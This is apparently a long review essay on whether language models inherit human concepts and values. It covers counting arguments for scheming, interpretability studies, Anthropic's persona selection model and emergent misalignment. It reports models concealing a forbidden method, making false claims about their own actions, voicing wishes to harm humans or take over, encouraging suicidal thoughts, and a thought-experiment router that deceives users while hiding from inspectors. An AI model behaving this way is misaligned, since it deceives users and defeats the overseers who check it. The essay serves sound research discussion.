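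In a discussion prompted by *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026), its author made the same point with a biological example. Of all the possible DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, since most such organisms would be blobs of brain tissue. Yet it isn't that hard for a selection process to produce legs repeatedly. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to create a process that reliably selects for not killing us.

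The toy example is also a little unrealistic, because it comes with a ready-made list of minds to count. No such list exists for real minds, and the post uses Bertrand's paradox to show why this matters. The puzzle starts with an equal-sided triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the edge. If we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

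- If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

All three methods treat every case alike, but each defines a case differently. The phrase "a random mind" is at least as vague, because someone who counts goals may get a very different answer from someone who counts brain designs or network parameter settings.

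### Pope's thin strands

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope answers Yudkowsky with a claim about how possible minds are distributed. He starts from the common observation that high-dimensional data, which take many numbers to describe, almost never fill the space available to them. They cluster on a manifold, a shape with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, it takes three numbers to locate a point in a room, but only one to say how far along a thread hanging in that room you are. Pope pictures the powerful minds that could arise in universes like ours as a sparse hairball of such threads with vast gaps between them.

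He then gives reasons to think that the threads we can reach are few and close to us, starting with learning methods. Researchers have tried networks that edit their own parameters, networks that learn to train other networks, simulated evolution, and imitations of the way biological neurons learn. Mostly these don't work very well. A lot of prediction followed by a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning does work, and Pope thinks the brain works in much the same way. Researchers weren't trying to copy the brain with this method, so he takes the match as a sign that few methods work at all.

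He argues that the learning method and the data largely determine the mind that results, and cites two experiments as evidence. His last reason is that training relies on human text, much of which comes from a single collection of web pages called Common Crawl. He adds the odd corollary that humans may be spread unusually widely among the minds we could build, because our lives differ more than the training sets do.

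The argument about learning methods is somewhat dated, because reinforcement learning is no longer the small final step in training that it was in March 2023. The convergence with the brain is also a single, very general comparison, since "mostly prediction, plus some reward" probably describes how rats learn too.

### What the two experiments measured

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* compares the internal representations of separately trained networks. A network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers partway through its processing. If you train the same design twice from different random starting points, the two networks produce lists that don't match. The researchers chose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and described every other input by how similar its list was to each anchor's list. These descriptions were largely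 the same for both networks. The researchers could then join the first half of one network to the second half of the other, and the combined network worked with no further training.

*Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True* concerns the path that a network takes during training. The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way and recorded its parameters at intervals. From these records they worked out a few directions, $v_1$ to $v_{40}$, that accounted for most of the movement. Then they went back to the starting parameters $\theta_0$ and trained again, but this time the network could only move along those directions:

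$$\theta = \theta_0 + a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_{40} v_{40}$$

Training now adjusted only the 40 numbers $a_1$ to $a_{40}$, but the network, which had nearly 30 million parameters, still learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. Pope infers that the "minds" this technique can reach form a manifold of at most 40 dimensions. He grants that ordinary training is much less restricted, but expects its manifold to be tiny too.

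Both results support the middle step of Pope's argument, that one recipe gives similar models each time. If a recipe produces a safe model once, it is more likely to do so again, and the same goes for an unsafe one. But the results are weak evidence about all the minds people could build. The 40 directions came from an ordinary training run of the same network, so they describe that run's path. A different starting point or task would presumably give another 40. Joining halves of networks likewise shows only that runs of similar designs on similar data resemble each other. To argue that the models resemble us, Pope relies entirely on the human text.

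Minds that vary along only a few dimensions can still differ greatly. A dial that runs from devotion to hatred has only one dimension. In an experiment that Pope himself later cited, Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks with similar parameters can behave very differently. They trained networks with an extra reward for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, yet they were usually close in parameter space to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

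### The counting argument for useless networks

Goldstein's result appears in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), which attacks a descendant of the mind-space argument. This is the counting argument for scheming, which Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had set out in a report. A scheming AI pretends to share our aims during training because it has other plans for later. According to the argument, an honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it scores well to get the chance to pursue it. There are therefore "more" schemers, so training should tend to produce one.

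Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that learns the general rule behind its training examples has to behave in a quite specific way on new examples, while one that merely memorises the training examples can do anything on new ones. There are far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a useless memoriser.

They work this out for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

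$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The network trained on 992 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ possibilities get all of those right, and the share of them that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet real networks learn to generalize, and larger networks usually generalize better, even though they can represent more bad solutions. This can't be because networks are unable to represent bad solutions, since Goldstein's poisoned networks do represent them. Those bad solutions lie close to the ones that training normally finds.

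Belrose and Pope say the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. They also deny that goals are the right thing to count. Counting goals makes most sense if an AI stores its goal separately, so that you could change the goal and leave the rest of the AI alone. Belrose and Pope expect training to produce a bundle of habits instead, since specialising is more efficient than staying ready for every possible goal. Wentworth, who thought the essay correctly refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument, said this was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans. He also pointed out that evolution shaped whole organisms at once and still gave them separate organs.

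The parody works against anyone who concludes that an outcome is likely just because there are more ways for it to happen. Belrose and Pope then conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much harder to defend, because refuting one argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They do give some independent reasons, but these are brief and fairly speculative. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. One reader replied that training might reward deception by accident, an objection that doesn't rely on a counting argument. Mythos redid a problem to hide its use of a forbidden method. This wasn't necessarily scheming in Carlsmith's sense, because Mythos may have had no long-term goal,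 but it did show that a model can learn to conceal things.

Others objected that the parody uses a problem engineers had already solved. When a network generalizes badly, its developers change the data or the method and try again, so the networks in use are the ones that generalized well. This process is reassuring about scheming only if developers can tell when a network is scheming.

### Counting programs instead of behaviours

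Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope counted behaviours, meaning complete lists of answers, when they should have counted the programs that produce those behaviours. He thinks the parody fails if one counts programs.

Suppose a network works like a computer file of 1,000 bits. A program that takes up $k$ bits leaves the rest of the file free to contain anything, so $2^{1000-k}$ different files contain it. If memorising the examples takes 500 bits and the general rule takes 100, then $2^{500}$ files memorise and $2^{900}$ follow the rule. Files that follow the rule are more numerous by a factor of $2^{400}$, although the rule is only one behaviour. A random file that fits the training examples will therefore almost certainly generalise.

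So a counting argument can predict that networks work, provided it favours simple programs. In a later discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes used this to rebuild the case for pessimism. "Pursue whatever the next few bits happen to describe" is a very short program, but it leaves the goal to chance, and nearly all the possible goals have nothing to do with human welfare. He argued that training wouldn't remove such goals, because an AI capable enough to understand its situation would give the right answers during training whatever its goal was.

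The argument depends mostly on that last step. In the addition example, a memoriser fails on the first new problem, but a capable schemer would pass new problems too, so we can't tell from good test results which kind of mind we have. This assumes that the AI already has a goal unrelated to its training, plans far ahead, and knows that it is in training. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out that sort of scheming. He adds that deception takes extra computation, because the schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts somewhat against schemers.

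An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) is a useful check on simpler systems. They trained an agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin. Pessimists expect this kind of failure, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed it. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, yet the agent learned the intended one. The agent wasn't clever enough to pretend, so the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's case.

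Belrose wasn't persuaded that real networks behave like random computer files. She replied that the claim that there are more parameter settings for schemers than for honest models is a factual one and could easily turn out false. Nobody in the discussion had counted them, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

### Bensinger's random plan

Pope had already had a similar argument over Bensinger's post. He replied on Twitter that Bensinger's intuition about training was "wildly wrong", because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, is nothing like sampling at random from all the settings that score well. He also used one of Bensinger's own points against him, asking why we should expect search processes to produce random-looking plans when human brains came out of a search process too and human plans don't look random. Bensinger copied the reply into the comments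 under his post and said that he hadn't answered it, but other people continued the argument.

Several of them thought Pope had misread the word "random". Bensinger had weighted his plans by length, so he already favoured simple ones. The paper that Pope cited used small networks of an unusual kind, and it suggested that training tends to find broad regions of good solutions. That is still sampling, but with a different inductive bias (the tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well).

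Some evidence suggests that gradient descent does roughly what Pope said it doesn't. One commenter cited research that compared ordinary training with repeatedly giving a network new random parameters until it happens to score well, and found that the two methods have quite similar inductive biases. This doesn't support Bensinger's conclusion, though, because simple behaviours correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated ones do, so drawing parameters at random strongly favours simple behaviours. As with Bertrand's circle, people are using "random" to describe different kinds of draw.

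Pope made the same point in his follow-up. You can describe any training process as a random draw with some weighting, so the pessimist has to say what the weighting is and how it differs from the one in human learning. A commenter asked whether any difference would be enough, since an arbitrary bias unlike ours would be unlikely to produce plans like ours. Pope answered that people's biases also differ from each other, and that training on human data passes on some humanlike biases. Another commenter put the burden of proof on whoever says things will probably be fine.

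Pope considered writing a full defence of the idea that brains and artificial networks have similar biases. He expected to find evidence on both sides, slightly or moderately favouring similarity, and expected the implications for safety to be "murky anyways". This is much more modest than the picture of threads in his original post.

### Searching from where we are

Gyges compares all counting arguments to creationism. A creationist calculates how few possible proteins are useful and concludes that none could have arisen by chance. But natural selection keeps what works and builds on it, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy, even though hitting on either from scratch is nearly impossible.

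On this view, AI developers also start their search from human data and existing models, and they can study each model before they build the next. The real equivalent of drawing a mind at random is an untrained network, which outputs noise. Gyges also finds pessimists inconsistent, because they accept that mind space has structure when they argue that most capable minds will seek power, but they don't look for structure that might help us.

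This objection is fair, but a structured search finds whatever it selects for, and that can still be harmful. Natural selection, for example, doesn't pick designs at random, yet it produced smallpox. Gyges more or less concedes this, accepting that incautious developers could cause a disaster and denying only that they must. Gyges is less convincing in claiming that the counting intuition is the only argument MIRI has ever had. Bensinger's list of ten reasons includes some that don't depend on the size of any space, such as the poor record of safety-critical software and the fact that developers can't see inside their models well enough to check what the models are aiming at.

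A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* made perhaps the best attempt to keep a role for counting, using numbers he said he had made up. He put the chance that a random neural network with superhuman abilities is friendly at 1 in $10^{9999}$. In his example, pretraining on human text raises that chance to about 20%, and post-training raises it to maybe 50%. He thinks the count is informative, but that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds. The post's author agreed that counting arguments are some evidence, but trusted them less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

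The 20% is a judgement about pretraining and would presumably be the same if the starting odds had a thousand fewer zeros, so it's hard to see what those odds contribute. Counting possible minds does show that friendliness needs a cause. Goertzel planned to supply one by designing the machine's goals and teaching it himself. For language models the main candidate is human text, and a pessimist who accepts its influence has to explain why training would still favour something else. Byrnes's schemers are one such explanation, but they come from a theory of how capable minds behave in training, which would be just as worrying if mind space were small.

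## Does learning to predict human text produce a humanlike mind?

Human text makes a friendly AI more likely only if a model that learns to predict people also comes to resemble them. Yudkowsky sees little reason to expect that, as he explains in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short essay about OpenAI's GPT language models. If he is right, the inheritance claim is doubtful no matter how small the space of possible minds is.

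### The actress and her part

Yudkowsky argues that a language model is like an actress playing someone she knows well, because pretraining rewards it for predicting human errors, whether or not it is prone to them itself. The actress can predict the person's mistakes in speech and reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone as that person. This is a problem for Cannell's comparison of pretraining to copying a network from its inputs and outputs, since the actress's outputs match the person's even though she produces them in a different way.

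Predicting text can also be much harder than writing it. Suppose each line of a web page gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The page's author only had to multiply, but a model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8,633, and factoring becomes extremely hard as the primes grow. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened in their experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method.

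Yudkowsky concludes that pretraining keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, since plenty of text takes more than human ability to predict. He also concludes that GPTs probably don't think the way humans do, because predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human.

Critics mostly disputed the conclusion about thinking. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that human brains also constantly predict their sensory input, and that predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would take as much understanding of the world as predicting the whole internet. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people predict sense data at the level where an AI predicts words. Another commenter pointed out that the extra difficulty is irrelevant, because only a difference between the tasks could lead to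 a different way of thinking. Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting people who believe that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. That rebuttal is narrower than his essay's conclusion and leaves open how the models think.

The reply about brains shows that a predictor can have a human mind, since we are examples, but not that a text predictor will have one. A perfect predictor of the internet would presumably be very strange, but real networks are far from perfect and have limited capacity. The most efficient way for them to predict people may be to use roughly the concepts that people use. One commenter called this a question for neuroscience and for interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers in both fields have since produced some evidence.

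### Does better prediction make a model more like us?

People read words more slowly when they didn't expect them. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the same quantity as the loss in pretraining. If a model's surprisals are high on the words that slow people down, its expectations resemble ours in at least that respect. For some years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but then the trend reversed. In the Pythia models, a research family saved at many stages of training, the match is best after about 2 billion word fragments of text and gets worse over the remaining 298 billion.

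Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer an explanation. The eyes have to move on before the brain has finished working out the sentence, so reading speed mostly follows crude statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Language models learn these statistics early in training and later replace them with better ways of predicting. Michaelov and Levy tested this with three families of models, saved at many points in training, and eye-tracking data from 470 people who read short passages and 14 who read a novel. The more closely a model's surprisals followed word-pair frequencies, the better they matched reading times (correlations of 0.88 to 0.99).

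This looks like Yudkowsky's actress, who gets better at her job by becoming less like us. But Michaelov and Levy also cite recent work finding that better models are better at predicting the N400, an electrical signal in the brain that appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word. So as models improve, they get worse at predicting our eye movements but better at predicting a later stage of our language processing, and both "more humanlike" and "less humanlike" are too simple to describe the change.

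The behaviour of finished assistants is just as mixed. Anthropic's essay on its persona selection model collects some examples. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model managing a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see why anyone would train a model to say these things, but you would expect them from a system that learned to talk from people who own laptops and wear blazers. Other behaviour is unlike what people usually do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 privately worked out that this was correct, answered no, and then contradicted itself.

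Anthropic explains such oddities as the network's failed attempts to portray a sensible assistant, just as a novelist who believes water boils at 50°C might have a chemist say so. That may well be true, but almost any inhuman behaviour could be explained as a poor portrayal of a human one. This makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone, whereas evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss in this way.

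### Brains, birds and banjos

A language model passes each word through a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers, the model's activations. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, asked whether the brain goes through similar stages in the same order. Three people listened to ten hours of audiobooks while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields that their brain activity produced. The researchers gave the same text to 22 language models. For each layer, and for each moment $t$ after the start of a word, they looked for the matrix $W_t$ that best converted the brain signals $X_t$ into the layer's activations $Y$. They then tested it on words they had held back:

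$$\text{match}(t) = \text{correlation between } Y \text{ and } X_t W_t$$

Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Untrained networks didn't show this order, so it comes from learning. It also depends on scale, since in the Pythia family the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest model, which could be due to chance, to 0.96 in the largest. Two models with designs very different from the usual transformer also showed this order, which supports Pope's view that the data matter more than the details of the method.

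The 0.99, though, measures only whether the stages come in the same order. Their content could still be very different. Three listeners is also a small sample, even at ten hours each.

The resemblance also doesn't keep growing as models improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Hosseini and colleagues that models match brain activity almost as well after 100 million words, roughly a child's worth of language, as after billions. Further training made the models better at predicting text but didn't improve the match. Models and brains may mostly share skill with language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers altered small models so that their activations matched people's brain responses to Harry Potter less well, and the models became worse at grammar and other linguistic tests.

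Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared the concepts of models and people in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked each of 77 models 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third, using 128 everyday objects, including lions, banjos and cars. They used the answers to build a map for each model, with similar objects close together, and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people.

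Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a humanlike map, ahead of model size and the amount of pretraining text. A simple version of the inheritance claim, in which pretraining supplies everything human, would not predict this. The result may be partly an artefact, because Studdiford and colleagues inferred the maps from answers, and a model with no instruction tuning may just be bad at answering questions. Two other results are more informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a less humanlike map than some much weaker models. And fastText, an older program that does little more than assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, did notably well. If fastText can organise nouns in a humanlike way, doing so requires very little of what we would call a mind.

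Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined the lists of numbers inside more than 40 models. They used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. When they grouped the items using only the models' numbers, the groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But people also think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and most models barely reflected such judgments, with a correlation with human ratings of under 0.2. The main figures come from the models' input layer, which doesn't yet take context into account and so is less likely to capture subtle distinctions. But the deeper layers that grouped items best matched the human ratings even less well.

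These studies broadly agree that models categorize things much as people do and process sentences through some of the same stages, but differ from people in the finer detail. Lappin (2026) is more sceptical, concluding from a review of recent work on language and reasoning, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, that fluent models tend to handle language differently from people and mostly learn less efficiently.

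### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A match between two sets of activations doesn't show how either system reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network from about 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then checked their findings by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

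The model follows two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other uses only the last digits and retrieves the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

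Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add by whatever means reduced the loss. This is a small case of what Yudkowsky described, in which a system gives a human account but works by a different process. The part of the model that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 also becomes active when it predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model can add 36 to 1959 to get a year ending in 5, which no human reader would think of doing.

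On other tasks, the model's reasoning seems more humanlike. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features for Texas and then arrives at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A person would probably go through the same two steps. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes, so these results don't show how much of the model's reasoning is humanlike.

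### The same board, different sides

Even if a model's concepts matched ours perfectly, that wouldn't show that it has our motives. Two chess players may see the board in exactly the same way while each wants the other to lose.

The point is easy to state exactly. Suppose a system represents each possible outcome $x$ as a list of numbers $f(x)$, covering things like how many people are hurt and how much money somebody makes. It then ranks outcomes by a weighted sum:

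$$U(x) = w \cdot f(x)$$

Suppose a second system has the same $f$ but the weights $-w$. The two systems represent everything identically and disagree about every choice where either has a preference. They would match perfectly on any test that compares only their representations. The studies of brains and concepts all estimate something like $f$, and none estimates $w$. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their experiment with 213 words for emotions and got similar results, but grouping fear with dread shows only that a model has learned how people use those words. Whether knowing what people value could lead a model to value it too is a separate question, which depends on how training uses that knowledge.

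With some reservations, the studies support the claim that language models inherit human concepts from text. The best case that they also inherit human motives comes from research on character.

### How a model gets a character

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out Anthropic's persona selection model in February 2026. They more or less accept Yudkowsky's distinction between the actress and her part. They compare the network to an author or actor, and attribute humanlike psychology only to the characters it has learned to simulate, which they call personas. Users talk to one of these personas, the Assistant.

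The process starts in pretraining, because much human writing is impossible to predict without some idea of what the people in it know and want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave the opening of a story to a base model, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been through pretraining. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job and doesn't know that he wants it too. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference, and to do that it had to keep track of Linda's ignorance and David's ambition. Over trillions of words, a model learns to simulate a huge range of people this way, along with fictional characters, ghosts and robots.

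Developers then turn the base model into a rudimentary assistant by presenting the user's question as one line of a transcript between a person and a helpful assistant. The model is still only predicting text, and the text it predicts is the assistant's next line. In an early version, 14 sample conversations were enough to establish what sort of assistant it was.

Post-training adjusts the network so that the Assistant's lines become more like the ones developers want. According to the theory, this mainly changes which character the network takes the Assistant to be. Each training example works as evidence about what sort of character would give this answer to this question. In its purest form this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

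$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Marks, Lindsey and Olah think the pure form is somewhat too strong, but it makes the theory's predictions easy to see.

### From insecure code to world domination

The theory's best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing security holes that it didn't mention. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model said it wanted to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples referred to neither.

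Suppose, for example, that the network initially assigns a very high probability to the Assistant being careful and honest, and is then given text in which the Assistant slips security holes into people's code.

| Possible character | Before training | Chance it adds a hole unasked | After 1 example | After 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 95% | 1% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| Careless | 4% | 30% | 44% | 33% |
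| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 22% | 67% |

After three examples, the malicious character is the most likely one, and a malicious character would be hostile to humanity as well as write insecure code. The calculation also predicts that this broader misalignment won't appear if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. All three characters would then supply it about equally often, so the example provides no evidence about which character is responding, and the percentages stay the same. Anthropic reports that models trained this way don't become broadly misaligned, although they learned from the same code. That result would be hard to explain if bad code simply damaged a model's values.

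In one of the stranger cases, a model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds also began giving the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment was broad but varied a lot from one test question to another. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This worked with activations from both base models and finished assistants. The result fits the idea that training brings out tendencies a model already had, but it doesn't show that those tendencies belong to a character. A network that had switched entirely to playing a villain might be expected to misbehave more evenly.

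### Looking for the character inside the network

Interpretability research gives more direct support. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Anthropic, found a feature they called the "toxic persona" in versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it. In pretraining text, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The narrow training seems to have strengthened a feature the model already used to portray bad people, rather than creating a new kind of malice.

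Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. A prompt that tells a model to act evil and training data that makes it evil both move its activations in the same direction. The theory predicts this, because it treats instructions and training as evidence about the same character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of 275 roles, from editor and jester to leviathan and hive. They had three open-weight models play each role and answer 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role from each model. They then averaged each model's activations for each role and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

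Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like reviewers and consultants, and the roles fell along it in nearly the same order. The model's ordinary assistant character was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the assistant the Assistant Axis. When they pushed a model away from the assistant, it was more likely to identify as another character, and when they pushed hard, it often started to write in a mystical style.

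The important finding for the inheritance claim is that the axis exists before post-training. The researchers compared the roles in the base and post-trained versions of one model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, and found that the main directions were nearly identical. The base model was reading answers that the finished assistant had written, so the comparison shows that it can tell the characters apart, but not that it would have written the answers itself. When the researchers pushed base models along the axis, though, the models favoured helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Post-training apparently placed the Assistant among human characters that the base model already represented. That placement is not very stable. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, one model drifted away from the assistant's end of the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

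This evidence probably somewhat overstates how much models inherit from human text. Anthropic acknowledges that people may find it easier to recognise features that a model inherits from human text than features it develops later. Also, Lu and colleagues' directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The researchers think the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of what the model is writing.

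The characters aren't all human, either. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about keeping its secret goal hidden, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example of a disastrous AI goal, and the model almost certainly learned it from people's writing about AI. Models therefore also learn our ideas about how machines behave, many of which are horror stories. Developers can add better stories to the training text, but how well that works is part of the wider question of steering.

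### The coin that came up heads

If a finished model were still a pure predictor with a well-chosen character, the Assistant's preferences should affect only the Assistant's lines. To test this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. If the coin lands heads, the model will calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, a kind of task it likes. If it lands tails, the model will have to write a program to help poison a city's water supply, a task it strongly dislikes. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it.

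The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, with the rest going to other words. The user is speaking here, and an AI model's preferences don't affect a coin flip, so a good predictor should give the two about equal probability. The base model behind Sonnet 4.5 did roughly that. The researchers tried 50 variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The finished model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, while the base model usually stayed near even.

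So post-training had done more than choose a character to play, because the preference also affected the model's expectations about the world. But the model often still behaves like a plain predictor outside conversations. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem.

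### What is behind the mask?

Anthropic describes a range of views about what, if anything, has goals besides the Assistant. At one extreme is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that AI researchers draw wearing a friendly mask. On this view the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, and might one day stop. At the other extreme the network is like a computer's operating system, a neutral simulator that has no more stake in what its characters do than the laws of physics have in what we do. Other views lie in between. Different findings would favour each of them:

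| View | Where the goals are | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | In the network itself, and possibly alien | The model abandons every recognisable character and steadily pursues an aim that no character in its training text would have |
| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play | The model switches characters in ways that serve what training rewarded, though none of the characters has that aim |
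| Actor | In another humanlike character, who is playing the Assistant | Features for a second character stay active behind the Assistant's lines and predict when it will misbehave |
| Author | In the story, or in an implied storyteller | A sincere Assistant turns bad when the conversation begins to resemble a story about corruption |
| Operating system | In the characters only | The Assistant's traits predict its behaviour in new situations, and preferences outside its own lines turn out to be a side effect |

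The coin test counts against the purest version of the operating-system view, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah say, but most of the other views can explain it. The network may have preferences of its own that mirror the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. One could try to separate these explanations by telling the model that another assistant, with the opposite tastes, will carry out the task. If the coin then favoured the other assistant's preferred task, that would support the explanation about stories, while if it still favoured Claude's, that would support the other two over it.

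There are general reasons to expect a language model's goal-directed behaviour to come mostly from the characters it simulates. A pretrained network can already simulate people with goals well, and training tends to reuse what is there, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any human text, as it did in programs that learned Go purely by playing against themselves and pursue victory very effectively. Marks, Lindsey and Olah say they are unsure how complete their theory is.

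The router view shows why this uncertainty matters for safety. In one thought experiment, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the answer, and an inspector who searched the network for signs of a dishonest character would find none even though the user had been deceived.

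## If a model understands human values, does it hold them?

There is fairly good evidence that language models learn human concepts from text, and right and wrong are human concepts. Two of the old replies explain why that might not make a model safe, and people on both sides often treat them as one. The first is that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down, so even a designer with good intentions can't design an AI to have them. The second is that an AI could understand our values perfectly and still not act on them.

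The same kind of story illustrates both replies. Somebody asks a powerful machine for something good and gets something horrible. But the replies lead to different expectations about language models. A machine that has learned our values from us should help a lot if the trouble is that nobody can describe them, but much less if the trouble is that the machine doesn't care about them.

### The burning building

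Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the complexity of value is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. Your mother is inside a burning building. The device doesn't understand speech, so you identify her with a photograph and specify a future in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Requiring that she be alive would not rule out terrible injuries, and each added condition leaves other gaps. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

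Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The digits of pi go on forever, but their complexity is low because a short program can print them. Yudkowsky claims that no short program produces human values. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he traces this to evolution, which gave us many separate desires instead of a single wish to have descendants.

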